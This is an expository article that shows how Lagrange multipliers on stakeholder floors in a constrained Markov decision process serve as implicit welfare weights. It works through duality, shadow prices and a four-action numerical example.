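# Lagrange multipliers on stakeholder constraints as implicit welfare weights

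## What does it mean to give each party a constraint in a decision problem?

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker maximises one expected total reward while keeping several others above set minimums. When each of those other rewards belongs to a person or group that the decisions affect, each minimum is a guarantee to that party. Solving the problem gives the best policy and a Lagrange multiplier for each guarantee. The multiplier is the rate at which the maximum achievable main reward falls as the guaranteed minimum rises. Under some conditions, it is also the weight that the policy implicitly gives to that party's welfare.

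Automated systems already make decisions of this kind. When rooftop solar panels produce more power than a local grid can carry, the grid operator has to refuse some of it, and somebody loses income. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Welfarist Control Design* to show how much the outcome depends on the operator's rule. The operator could minimise the total power refused, minimise the largest single refusal, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of accepted power. The amount refused from each household will generally differ between these rules.

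### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A state is everything about the present that matters for what comes next. On the grid, it might include the weather and the load on each line. At every step, the decision-maker observes the state s and takes an action a, such as cutting one household's output. The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The first state comes from a starting distribution μ.

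An ordinary MDP has one reward function. With several parties, each party i has its own reward function rᵢ(s, a) over the same states and actions. Party 0 is the operator, whose reward the decision-maker maximises, and parties 1 to n are the others. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a randomised policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). A party's value under a policy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled:

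Vᵢ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes values easier to read by expressing them as an average per step. The discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ gives a party that receives 5 at every step a value of 5.

### Floors instead of weights

The familiar way to serve several parties with one policy is to maximise a weighted sum of their values, w₀V₀ + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, where wᵢ is party i's welfare weight. Hall and colleagues describe such weights as the relative social importance of the parties. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so the operator's weight, w₀, can be fixed at 1. A weight of 2 on party 1 then means that one unit of value for party 1 counts as much as two units for the operator.

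Economists often attach the weight to money instead. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, define a person's weight as the value society puts on an additional dollar of consumption for that person. They distinguish these weights from "Pareto weights", which multiply people's utilities. The wᵢ above are closer to Pareto weights, since they multiply values.

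If the weights are fixed in advance, the choice of policy can depend on the units used to measure each party's reward. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one party's reward function can change which policy maximises the sum, even though that party's preferences between policies stay the same. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale than the rest can dominate the total even with a small weight. A guaranteed minimum also has units, but if a party's rewards and its minimum are both doubled, the same policies meet the minimum as before.

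A weight also sets a rate of exchange between objectives, and the outcome is known only once the problem is solved. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none produced 70%. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, against 84% when they trained with the 70% level as an explicit constraint. They acknowledge that a finer search may well find a weight in the gap, so the experiment is evidence that a suitable weight can be hard to find, not that none exists.

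Adding requirements makes it harder to find penalty weights that work. In an experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a navigating agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, and every penalty weight in the search achieved that. Once the agent also had to keep out of lava, most combinations of weights produced an agent that broke a requirement or navigated badly. A required level, by contrast, means the same thing however many others there are. In the example from *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a classifier must find 80% of the true cases in India, whether or not it must also meet a hundred similar requirements for other places.

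Another argument for constraints is accountability. Anyone can check whether a policy reaches a stated level, and lowering that level visibly changes the problem. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but Ramirez and colleagues note that it can look like routine tuning.

People asked to choose a principle of distribution seem to like minimums too. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had groups agree on a principle under conditions that approximated John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose without knowing their own place in society. The groups overwhelmingly preferred to maximise average income subject to a floor, rather than maximise the welfare of the worst-off as Rawls's theory predicts. Because they chose to maximise everybody's average and not one operator's reward, the result supports floors in general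 more than it supports putting an operator first.

The constrained problem adopts this form. It is to choose a policy π that

maximises V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every party i = 1, …, n.

The number bᵢ is party i's floor. Computer scientists who work on formal verification call the same problem a "numerical query". *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) gives an example in which the highest probability of reaching one state is 0.3 when another state must be reached with a probability of at least 0.7.

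Floors also have drawbacks. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may draw a sharper line than the problem warrants when a quantity has no natural threshold. The constrained problem also gives no credit for raising a party above its floor, and a designer can set floors that no single policy can meet.

### Shares of time

Optimising over policies directly is awkward, because a choice in one state alters how often every later state comes up. The standard remedy is to work with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

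x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

These shares are never negative and add up to 1. They also have to fit together, since a policy can only spend time in a state that it starts in or moves into. The flow equation expresses this for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).

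The left side is the share of time spent in s. The first term on the right is the contribution from starting in s. Every other visit to s comes one step after taking some action a′ in some state s′, and the factor γ accounts for that delay.

A two-state problem from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this. In the left state, the decision-maker can stay or move right; in the right state, it can only stay. Suppose it starts on the left, γ is 0.5, and the policy moves right with probability one half at each step. Then staying left, moving right and staying right each have a share of 1/3. The flow equation for the right state holds because 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. If the operator earns 1 for the move and 1 for each step on the right, its value is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If a second party loses 1 on the move and earns 1 for each step on the right, its value is −1/3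 + 1/3 = 0.

That last calculation works in general. A party's value is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the share of time in which it occurs:

Vᵢ = Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Every value is therefore linear in x. Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). (In states the policy never visits, it can take any action.) Every policy that depends on the whole history has the same occupancy measure, and so the same values, as some memoryless policy.

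The constrained problem thus becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective and only linear constraints. The objective is to maximise Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a) over non-negative x, subject to one flow equation per state and one floor per party. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this formulation. Standard software can solve the program when the transition probabilities are known.

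Linearity also means that, with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof. If a policy always takes one action in each state, its occupancy measure cannot be an average of two different ones, since neither could put any weight on an action the policy never takes. Conversely, each corner of a polytope is the unique best point for some linear objective. A linear objective on x is a reward function, and every MDP with a single reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so each corner must correspond to a deterministic policy.

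The achievable set is the set of vectors (V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ) that some policy, deterministic or randomised, can produce. Because the values are linear in x, this set is also a polytope. Li and colleagues prove that deterministic policies attain its corners, though some deterministic policies may produce other points in the set. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, obtain the same geometry for undiscounted long-run averages, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. Each floor removes the part of the achievable set where its party gets too little, and the constrained problem is to find the highest operator value in what remains.

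An outcome in the achievable set is Pareto optimal when no party, including the operator, can do better without another doing worse. This is a weak requirement, but some popular measures of fairness violate it. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome in which two people have losses of 1 and 2 with one in which they each lose 3. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, ranks the second outcome as better, although both people are worse off. A solution to the constrained problem can fail to be Pareto optimal only if another outcome is equally good for the operator, better for some other party and worse for none. Any outcome at least as good for everyone would meet the same floors, so it could not give the operator more than the solution does. Pareto optimality alone does not protect anyone, because a policy that gives the operator the most it can get and leaves the others with nothing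 may well be Pareto optimal.

### A problem with four actions

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand. It has a single state, an operator, three other parties and four actions. The table lists the reward each party gets per step from each action, with the floors in the last row.

| Action | Operator | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
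| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Floor | none | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With only one state, the flow equation reduces to the requirement that the shares of time x_A, x_B, x_C and x_D add up to 1, and the discount factor drops out. The linear program is to maximise 10x_A + 6x_B + 2x_C + x_D over non-negative shares, subject to

- 8x_B + 4x_D ≥ 4 for party 1,
- 4x_C + 2x_D ≥ 1 for party 2,
- 8x_A + 4x_C + 8x_D ≥ 2 for party 3.

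With no floors, the operator would always choose A and get 10, which suits party 3 but leaves parties 1 and 2 with nothing. D alone meets every floor, so the problem has a solution, but D gives the operator only 1. An equal mix of A and B gives the operator 8 and parties 1 and 3 4 each, but party 2 gets 0, which is below its floor.

To mix actions here, the policy draws a new action at each step, using each action's share of time as its probability. In a larger problem with many states, A, B, C and D can stand for four deterministic policies, and the rows of the table can give the values those policies produce. The decision-maker can then mix the policies by drawing one at the start and following it throughout. Drawing again in every state with the same probabilities would generally give a different result, because the policies visit states at different rates. Suppose two policies differ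 in only one state, and the first visits that state three times as often as the second. By a formula of Luo and Pappas, a policy that draws at each step must then take the first policy's action in that state with probability 0.75, rather than 0.5, to match an equal mix of the two.

Both methods produce the same values, and a floor constrains only these values, which are expectations. If the decision-maker draws once between A and B, party 1 has a value of 4, which meets its floor, but half the time the draw selects A and party 1 receives nothing.

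## What does a party's multiplier measure?

A party's Lagrange multiplier measures how much the operator's objective worsens, per unit, when the party's floor is raised slightly. It first enters the mathematics as a penalty for missing that floor.

### Charging for shortfalls

Suppose that the decision-maker no longer has to meet the floors but has to pay for missing them. Each party i has a price λᵢ ≥ 0, and every unit by which party i falls short of its floor costs the objective λᵢ. The Lagrangian is the objective with these charges included:

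L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ), summed over the parties i = 1, …, n.

The charge also works in reverse, since a party above its floor earns the objective a credit at the same rate.

If a policy meets every party's floor, the smallest value L can take as the multipliers vary is V₀, reached when they are all zero. If some party falls short of its floor, raising that party's multiplier lowers L without limit. The policy with the highest worst-case L therefore solves the original constrained problem.

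The dual problem reverses the order. The prices come first, and the policy is the best response to them:

d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

A policy that meets the floors has an L of at least V₀, because none of the terms λᵢ(Vᵢ − bᵢ) is negative. So for every list of prices λ, d(λ) is an upper bound on V\*, the best operator value that the floors allow. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that this problem is convex and has only one variable per constraint, however large the set of policies is.

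Computing d(λ) for fixed multipliers λ means solving an ordinary MDP. The floors enter L only through the constant −Σ λᵢbᵢ, which doesn't affect the choice of policy, so the best response is the policy that maximises the expected discounted value of the combined reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ. This reward is a weighted sum with the operator's weight fixed at 1, so the multipliers look like welfare weights.

### The dual linear program

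With finitely many states and actions, the dual problem is itself a linear program. The version of the constrained problem in terms of shares of time has a flow equation for each state as well as a floor for each party, so each flow equation gets a multiplier too, v(s). The full Lagrangian is then

Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a) + Σ λᵢ [ Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) − bᵢ ] + Σ v(s) [ (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) − Σₐ x(s, a) ].

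Collecting everything that multiplies a particular share x(s, a) gives

x(s, a) · [ r₀(s, a) + Σ λᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s) ],

and the terms without any x are (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ λᵢbᵢ.

Now maximise over non-negative x. If the bracket is positive for some state and action, a larger and larger share makes the total infinite, and an infinite upper bound is useless. If no bracket is positive, the best choice is to make every product zero, and only the terms without x remain. The lowest upper bound is therefore the solution of the following program:

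minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ λᵢbᵢ

subject to v(s) ≥ r₀(s, a) + Σ λᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a, and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every party i.

The inequality requires v(s) to be at least the combined reward from any action in s plus the discounted v of the next state. For fixed λ, the smallest v that satisfies this everywhere is the highest total discounted combined reward that a policy can earn from each state. The factor (1 − γ)μ(s) turns these totals into a per-step average over the starting states.

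Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the same pair of programs using totals instead of per-step averages. The multipliers λᵢ are the same because switching to totals rescales the objective and the floors by the same factor.

### Strong duality and complementary slackness

For linear programs, the lowest upper bound equals V\* whenever the original problem has a solution. This result is called strong duality. Here it requires that some policy meets all the floors and that the operator's value cannot grow without limit. The second condition holds when there are finitely many states and actions, because the rewards are bounded and the shares of time add up to 1.

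Strong duality has a useful consequence. Let π\* be an optimal policy and λ\* an optimal list of prices. Then

V₀(π\*) = d(λ\*) ≥ L(π\*, λ\*) = V₀(π\*) + Σ λᵢ\* (Vᵢ(π\*) − bᵢ) ≥ V₀(π\*).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them has the same value. Therefore π\* is a best response to the prices λ\*, and each product λᵢ\*(Vᵢ(π\*) − bᵢ) is zero, a condition called complementary slackness. A party that gets more than its floor thus has a multiplier of zero. Complementary slackness also applies to actions. An optimal policy spends time on an action only if the action's dual inequality holds with equality, meaning that no other action in that state does better by the combined reward.

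A party can also get exactly its floor while its multiplier is zero. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 0. The solution, x = 0, is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is zero because x = 0 would be the best choice even without the constraint.

### Solving the four-action problem

With one state, it is simplest to write w for (1 − γ)v. The dual program is then to minimise w − 4λ₁ − λ₂ − 2λ₃ over non-negative prices, subject to one inequality per action:

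- w ≥ 10 + 8λ₃ for A,
- w ≥ 6 + 8λ₁ for B,
- w ≥ 2 + 4λ₂ + 4λ₃ for C,
- w ≥ 1 + 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ + 8λ₃ for D.

For small problems, Lee recommends guessing which constraints matter and then checking the guess. Here, A is best for the operator, B is the most efficient way to serve party 1, and C is the most efficient way to serve party 2, so a natural guess is that the policy mixes only these three, not D. Suppose also that party 3 ends up above its floor. Then B must supply all of party 1's 4 units, so 8x_B = 4 and x_B = 1/2. C must supply party 2's single unit, so 4x_C = 1 and x_C = 1/4. The remaining quarter of the time goes to A.

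By complementary slackness, party 3 has a multiplier of 0, and the inequalities for A, B and C must hold with equality. A gives w = 10, B gives 6 + 8λ₁ = 10, and C gives 2 + 4λ₂ = 10. The multipliers are therefore 0.5 for party 1 and 2 for party 2.

Both parts of the guess hold up. Party 3 gets 8 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/4 = 3, above its floor of 2, and D has a lower combined reward than the other three actions:

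| Action | Operator | 0.5 × party 1 | 2 × party 2 | 0 × party 3 | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The operator's value is 10 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 6. The dual program gives the same figure: 10 − 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 − 0 × 2 = 6.

### Checking the answer without the solver

The agreement between the two figures proves that the mix is optimal. For any policy, V₀ + 0.5V₁ + 2V₂ is an average of the numbers in the last column of the table, so it cannot exceed 10. A policy that meets the floors has V₁ ≥ 4 and V₂ ≥ 1, so the second and third terms add up to at least 4. That leaves at most 6 for the operator, which the mix of A, B and C achieves.

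This argument holds no matter how someone found the mix and the prices. In a problem with thousands of states, a sceptical party could check the solver's output in the same way. It would confirm that the shares of time satisfy the flow equations and the floors, check one dual inequality for each state and action, and compare the two totals. This is far less work than solving the problem again.

Imperfect multipliers still give a useful bound. If the solver had reported multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 0, the largest combined reward would still be 10, and the upper bound would be 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Anyone could then conclude that the mix is within 1 of the best possible. The check takes the rewards and transition probabilities as given, so it can't reassure a party that disputes how the model measures its interests.

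### Slater's condition

Strong duality guarantees that optimal multipliers exist, but they could be enormous. To rule that out, theorists usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy π̄ to beat every floor strictly. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) includes a standard bound on the multipliers under this condition:

λ₁\* + … + λₙ\* ≤ (V₀(π\*) − V₀(π̄)) / (the smallest margin by which π̄ beats a floor).

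This is because π̄ cannot have a higher Lagrangian value than π\* at the optimal multipliers. The margins by which π̄ exceeds the floors, each weighted by its multiplier, therefore add up to at most what the operator loses by using π̄ instead of π\*. That total is also at least the sum of the multipliers times the smallest margin.

In the four-action problem, D does not satisfy Slater's condition, because it gives party 1 exactly the required 4, with no margin. A mix of 17.5% A, 52.5% B and 30% C satisfies it, giving the three parties 4.2, 1.2 and 2.6 and the operator 5.5. The smallest margin is 0.2 and the operator gets 0.5 less than at the optimum, so the multipliers can add up to at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which happens to be their exact sum. Other policies give looser bounds, such as 7.5 for a mix of three quarters D and one quarter B.

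Without the condition, the optimal multipliers may have no upper limit. Suppose only party 1 has a floor, set at 8. Only B meets it, and no policy exceeds it. Strong duality still holds, with both programs giving 6, but every number from 0.5 upwards is an optimal multiplier, so a solver could correctly return 0.5 or 5,000.

Problems with infinitely many states need more care. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no gap between the two linear programs for certain problems with countably infinite state spaces, "under appropriate conditions".

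### Zero gap over all policies

When the problem is written directly in terms of policies instead of as a linear program, the operator's value is not a concave function of the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their values. The textbook theorem that rules out a duality gap in convex problems therefore does not apply.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero all the same. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions, where the linear program has infinitely many variables. It assumes that the rewards are bounded and that Slater's condition holds. The proof looks at V\*(b), the operator's best value as a function of the floors. Take two lists of floors, b and b′, with optimal policies π and π′. Some policy has the average of their occupancy measures as its own, so its values are the averages of theirs, and it meets the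 average of the two lists of floors. The best policy for those floors does at least as well, which gives

V\*(½b + ½b′) ≥ ½V\*(b) + ½V\*(b′).

The same holds for any other proportions, so V\* is concave in the floors, even though V₀ is not concave in the policy. A standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

The result depends on all policies being available, including randomised ones. If the decision-maker in the four-action problem had to pick a single action rather than randomise, it would have to be D, which gives the operator 1. The best upper bound would still be 6, because a single action is always among the best responses to any given multipliers. The gap would be 5, and the multipliers would describe trade-offs around a mix that the decision-maker could not use.

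A neural network can also represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues showed that in this case the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. In a small simulation, they had an agent cross a river by one of two bridges, avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best response to each price exactly, and it grew when they forced the agent to treat larger blocks of the map alike.

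### From price to slope

The dual program also shows that V\*(b) is piecewise linear and concave. The floors appear only in the dual's objective, so changing them does not change the set of allowed prices. That set has finitely many corners, at least one of which is optimal. Each corner gives a value of the form "constant − Σ λᵢbᵢ", which is linear in the floors, and V\*(b) is the lowest of these values. The lecture notes *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* prove the corresponding result for minimisation problems, where the best value is convex.

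The shadow price of a floor is the rate at which the operator's best value falls as the floor rises. Let λ be an optimal list of multipliers for the floors b. If the floors change to b′, these prices are still allowed in the dual program, though they may no longer be optimal, so they still give an upper bound:

V\*(b′) ≤ V\*(b) − Σ λᵢ (b′ᵢ − bᵢ).

Raise party i's floor by a small amount ε and leave the others alone. The operator loses at least λᵢε. Lower the floor by ε instead, and the operator gains at most λᵢε. The slope of V\* is thus −λᵢ or steeper on the way up, and −λᵢ or shallower on the way down. Where V\* has a derivative, the two slopes are equal, and

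−∂V\*/∂bᵢ = λᵢ.

At a point where two linear pieces meet, the slopes can differ, and then more than one multiplier is optimal.

We can check this by hand in the four-action problem. To give party 1 one more unit, the decision-maker must shift 1/8 of the time from A to B, and the operator loses (10 − 6)/8 = 0.5. To give party 2 one more unit, it must shift 1/4 of the time from A to C, and the operator loses (10 − 2)/4 = 2. Party 3 already has more than its floor, so the operator loses nothing if that floor rises slightly. The three multipliers are therefore 0.5, 2 and 0.

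The multiplier measures how much the operator's value changes per unit change in a party's floor, after the decision-maker has adjusted the policy. If party 1's floor rises from 4 to 4.4 and the mix stays the same, the operator still gets 6 but party 1 falls short. At the new optimum of 20% A, 55% B and 25% C, the operator gets 5.8. The drop of 0.2 is exactly the multiplier, 0.5, times the 0.4 increase in the floor. The multiplier also has units, which in Lee's example are dollars per kilowatt because the objective is in dollars and the constraint in kilowatts.

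The new mix uses the same three actions as the old one, in different proportions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) proved in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that, in general, if an optimal policy's probabilities are changed without introducing any action it never used, and the slack constraints still hold, the new policy is optimal for the levels it delivers to the other parties. For the version with exact levels instead of minimums, they prove this by showing that the old multipliers still certify the new policy. A policy that introduces a new action has no such guarantee, however slight the change. In the four-action problem, for each 1% of the time spent on D, the operator gets 0.03 less than it could from a mix of A, B and C that delivers the same values to parties 1 and 2.

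Research on this kind of sensitivity goes back at least to 1991, when Altman and Shwartz published *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*. They related several constrained problems to one generic linear program and used it to study the effects of changing the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the costs. Linear programming for sequential decisions is older, and they cite a 1960 paper on it by Manne.

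### How far the price holds

A multiplier is exact only on its own linear piece. With the other floors unchanged, party 1's multiplier is 0.5 for any floor between 0 and 5. At 5, the mix contains so little A that party 3 gets only its minimum of 2. Above 5, the decision-maker must add D to keep party 3 at that minimum, and the operator loses 1 instead of 0.5 for each further unit party 1 receives. Above 6, no policy meets all three floors.

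The old multiplier still gives an upper bound on the optimum outside its own piece. For a floor of 5.5, the original multipliers give a bound of 10 − 0.5 × 5.5 − 2 = 5.25, while the true optimum is 5. A multiplier can therefore understate what the operator would lose from a large increase in a floor and overstate what it would gain from a large cut, but never the reverse. Tercan and Ozay use the same idea to bound the optimum when the distribution of starting states changes, without solving the problem again, and note that it also covers changes to the constraint levels. In their numerical comparison of three methods, this one gave the tightest upper bounds, though it gives no lower bound.

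Two simulations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) show how much the range can vary. Both have ceilings instead of floors, so the multiplier is the gain from raising the limit. In the first, an owner may spend at most 20% of the (discounted) time replacing an engine. The multiplier is 6.0909, and solving the problem again with slightly higher and lower limits gives the same slope. Never replacing the engine earns 3.4545, while the best policy within the limit earns 4.6727. The average gain over the whole range from zero to 20% is therefore 6.09 per unit of replacement time, the same as the marginal gain.

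In the second simulation, a factory has a limit on its carbon emissions. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3 tons, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Switching a unit of output from dirty to clean energy therefore costs 3 more and cuts emissions by 2.5 tons, or 1.20 per ton, which matches the multiplier. The limit of 31.35 tons is 30% of what the factory would emit without it. At 1.20 per ton, removing the limit could raise the factory's profit by at most about 88. Profit actually rises from 186.4 to 273.0, an increase of just under 87.

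## In what sense is a multiplier a welfare weight?

A multiplier is a welfare weight in the sense that a policy that is optimal under the floors is also among those that maximise a weighted sum without them. This sum is the operator's value plus each party's value multiplied by that party's multiplier. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights is also optimal under some set of floors.

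### From floors to weights and back

Going from floors to weights takes only strong duality, which makes an optimal policy π\* a best response to the optimal multipliers λ\*. Without the constant −Σ λᵢ\*bᵢ, this means that for every policy π,

V₀(π\*) + Σ λᵢ\* Vᵢ(π\*) ≥ V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ\* Vᵢ(π).

In the four-action problem, with the multipliers 0.5, 2 and 0 as weights, the optimal mix reaches the highest possible weighted sum, 10. Raising party 2's welfare by one unit lowers the operator's by 2, so a decision-maker who valued party 2's welfare at twice the operator's would have no reason to shift the mix in either direction. An observer who saw only the policy could not tell whether floors or weights had produced it.

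For the other direction, let π̂ be a policy that maximises V₀ + Σ wᵢVᵢ for some non-negative weights wᵢ. Set each party's floor at exactly what π̂ delivers, so that bᵢ = Vᵢ(π̂). Then any policy π that meets these floors satisfies

V₀(π) ≤ V₀(π̂) − Σ wᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π̂)) ≤ V₀(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ maximises the weighted sum. The second holds because π gives every party at least as much as π̂ does and no weight is negative. So π̂ is the best policy for the operator under these floors, and the weights wᵢ are optimal multipliers for them.

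Equal weights provide an example. If everybody in the four-action problem has a weight of 1, A scores 18, B 14, C 10 and D 15. The best policy is always to choose A, which solves the constrained problem with floors of 0, 0 and 8. This is also what the operator would choose if it ignored everyone else, so counting all parties equally does nothing for parties 1 and 2. (Multipliers of zero are optimal for these floors too, since one policy can have several sets of weights.)

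The step from weights to floors works for any set of policies, but the step from floors to weights requires the achievable set to be convex, which randomisation ensures. Suppose party 3 does not exist and the decision-maker has to pick a single action. D is still the only action that meets the floors, but no non-negative weights make it the best one. An equal mix of B and C would give the two parties the same 4 and 2 as D, and the operator 4 instead of 1, so B or C must score higher than D whatever the weights.

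### The weights as a touching plane

The equivalence can be shown geometrically for the operator and party 1 alone, with the operator's value on the horizontal axis and party 1's on the vertical axis. The four actions are the points (10, 0), (6, 8), (2, 0) and (1, 4), and the achievable set is the quadrilateral with these corners. If the only floor is party 1's floor of 4, the solution is (8, 4), halfway along the edge from A to B.

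Outcomes with the same weighted sum V₀ + 0.5V₁ lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line outwards. The line for a sum of 10 runs along the edge from A to B, and the rest of the achievable set lies on the side with lower sums. An arrow that goes 1 unit along the operator's axis and 0.5 units along party 1's is perpendicular to this line. It is called a normal vector, and its components are the weights.

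Adding party 2 turns the line into the plane V₀ + 0.5V₁ + 2V₂ = 10. The plane touches the achievable set along the triangle with corners A, B and C, while D lies below it with a sum of 7. Party 3 would add a fourth axis. Because party 3's weight is zero, the plane runs parallel to that axis, so changing party 3's value alone never moves an outcome off the plane.

The picture also shows why one number can be both a shadow price and a welfare weight. The slope of the achievable set's edge is the rate at which the decision-maker can exchange one party's value for another's, and the slope of the plane is the rate at which a decision-maker with those weights would be willing to do so. The two rates are equal where the plane is tangent to the edge.

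### When the objective already counts the parties

A public body might prefer to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's values rather than one operator's reward, and add floors as a safeguard. The classic argument for a weighted sum is John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. Under this theorem, if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

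If party i already has a weight wᵢ in the objective, its effective weight is wᵢ + λᵢ. The proof is the same as before, with the weighted sum in place of V₀. If the objective in the four-action problem becomes V₀ + V₂ and the floors are unchanged, the optimal mix stays the same, party 2's multiplier falls from 2 to 1, and its effective weight is still 1 + 1 = 2. Up to a weight of 2, each increase in the designer's own weight on party 2 reduces the multiplier by the same amount.

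Beyond that point, party 2's floor no longer binds. With an objective of V₀ + 3V₂, the best policy is an equal mix of B and C, which gives party 2 twice its minimum and reduces its multiplier to zero. But party 1's multiplier rises from 0.5 to at least 1, because time spent on B for party 1 now displaces C, which is worth 14 under the new objective, rather than A, which is worth 10.

This dependence on circumstances distinguishes effective weights from Harsanyi's, which describe a preference over all prospects and so stay the same when the available options change. Multipliers depend on the floors and on what is achievable. If the objective is again V₀, raising party 1's floor from 4 to 5.5 increases the weights of all three parties, with the multipliers going from 0.5, 2 and 0 to 1, 2.5 and 0.5.

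The objective can also be a concave function W of all the values, such as the sum of their logarithms. In that case, party i's effective weight is its slope in the objective plus its multiplier:

∂W/∂Vᵢ + λᵢ.

Let V\* be the solution and V any other achievable outcome. V\* maximises W + Σ λᵢVᵢ over the achievable set, so moving a small distance from V\* towards V cannot increase this quantity. Therefore Σ (∂W/∂Vᵢ + λᵢ)(Vᵢ − Vᵢ\*) ≤ 0, where the slopes are measured at V\* and the sum includes the operator with a multiplier of zero. So V\* also maximises the weighted sum of the Vᵢ with effective weights ∂W/∂Vᵢ + λᵢ, fixed at their values at V\*. Dividing all the weights by the operator's slope, if it is positive, restores the convention that the operator has a weight of 1.

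The next table shows this calculation for the sum of the logarithms of all four values, where the slope for each value is 1 divided by that value. Without floors, the best policy is 21.25% A, 11.25% B, 2.5% C and 65% D, which leaves party 1 below its usual floor of 4. With the three floors, the best policy is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds D.

| | Operator | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
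|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without floors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Value with floors | 3.33 | 4 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Slope of the objective, with floors | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Multiplier | none | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Effective weight relative to the operator | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Here the multiplier is only a sixth of party 1's weight. Treating the multipliers alone as welfare weights would also give parties 2 and 3 zero weight, although party 2 has the largest weight of all. The two terms also move in opposite directions. Raising party 1 from 3.5 to 4 lowers its slope from 0.29 to 0.25, because a logarithm rises more slowly the more a party already has.

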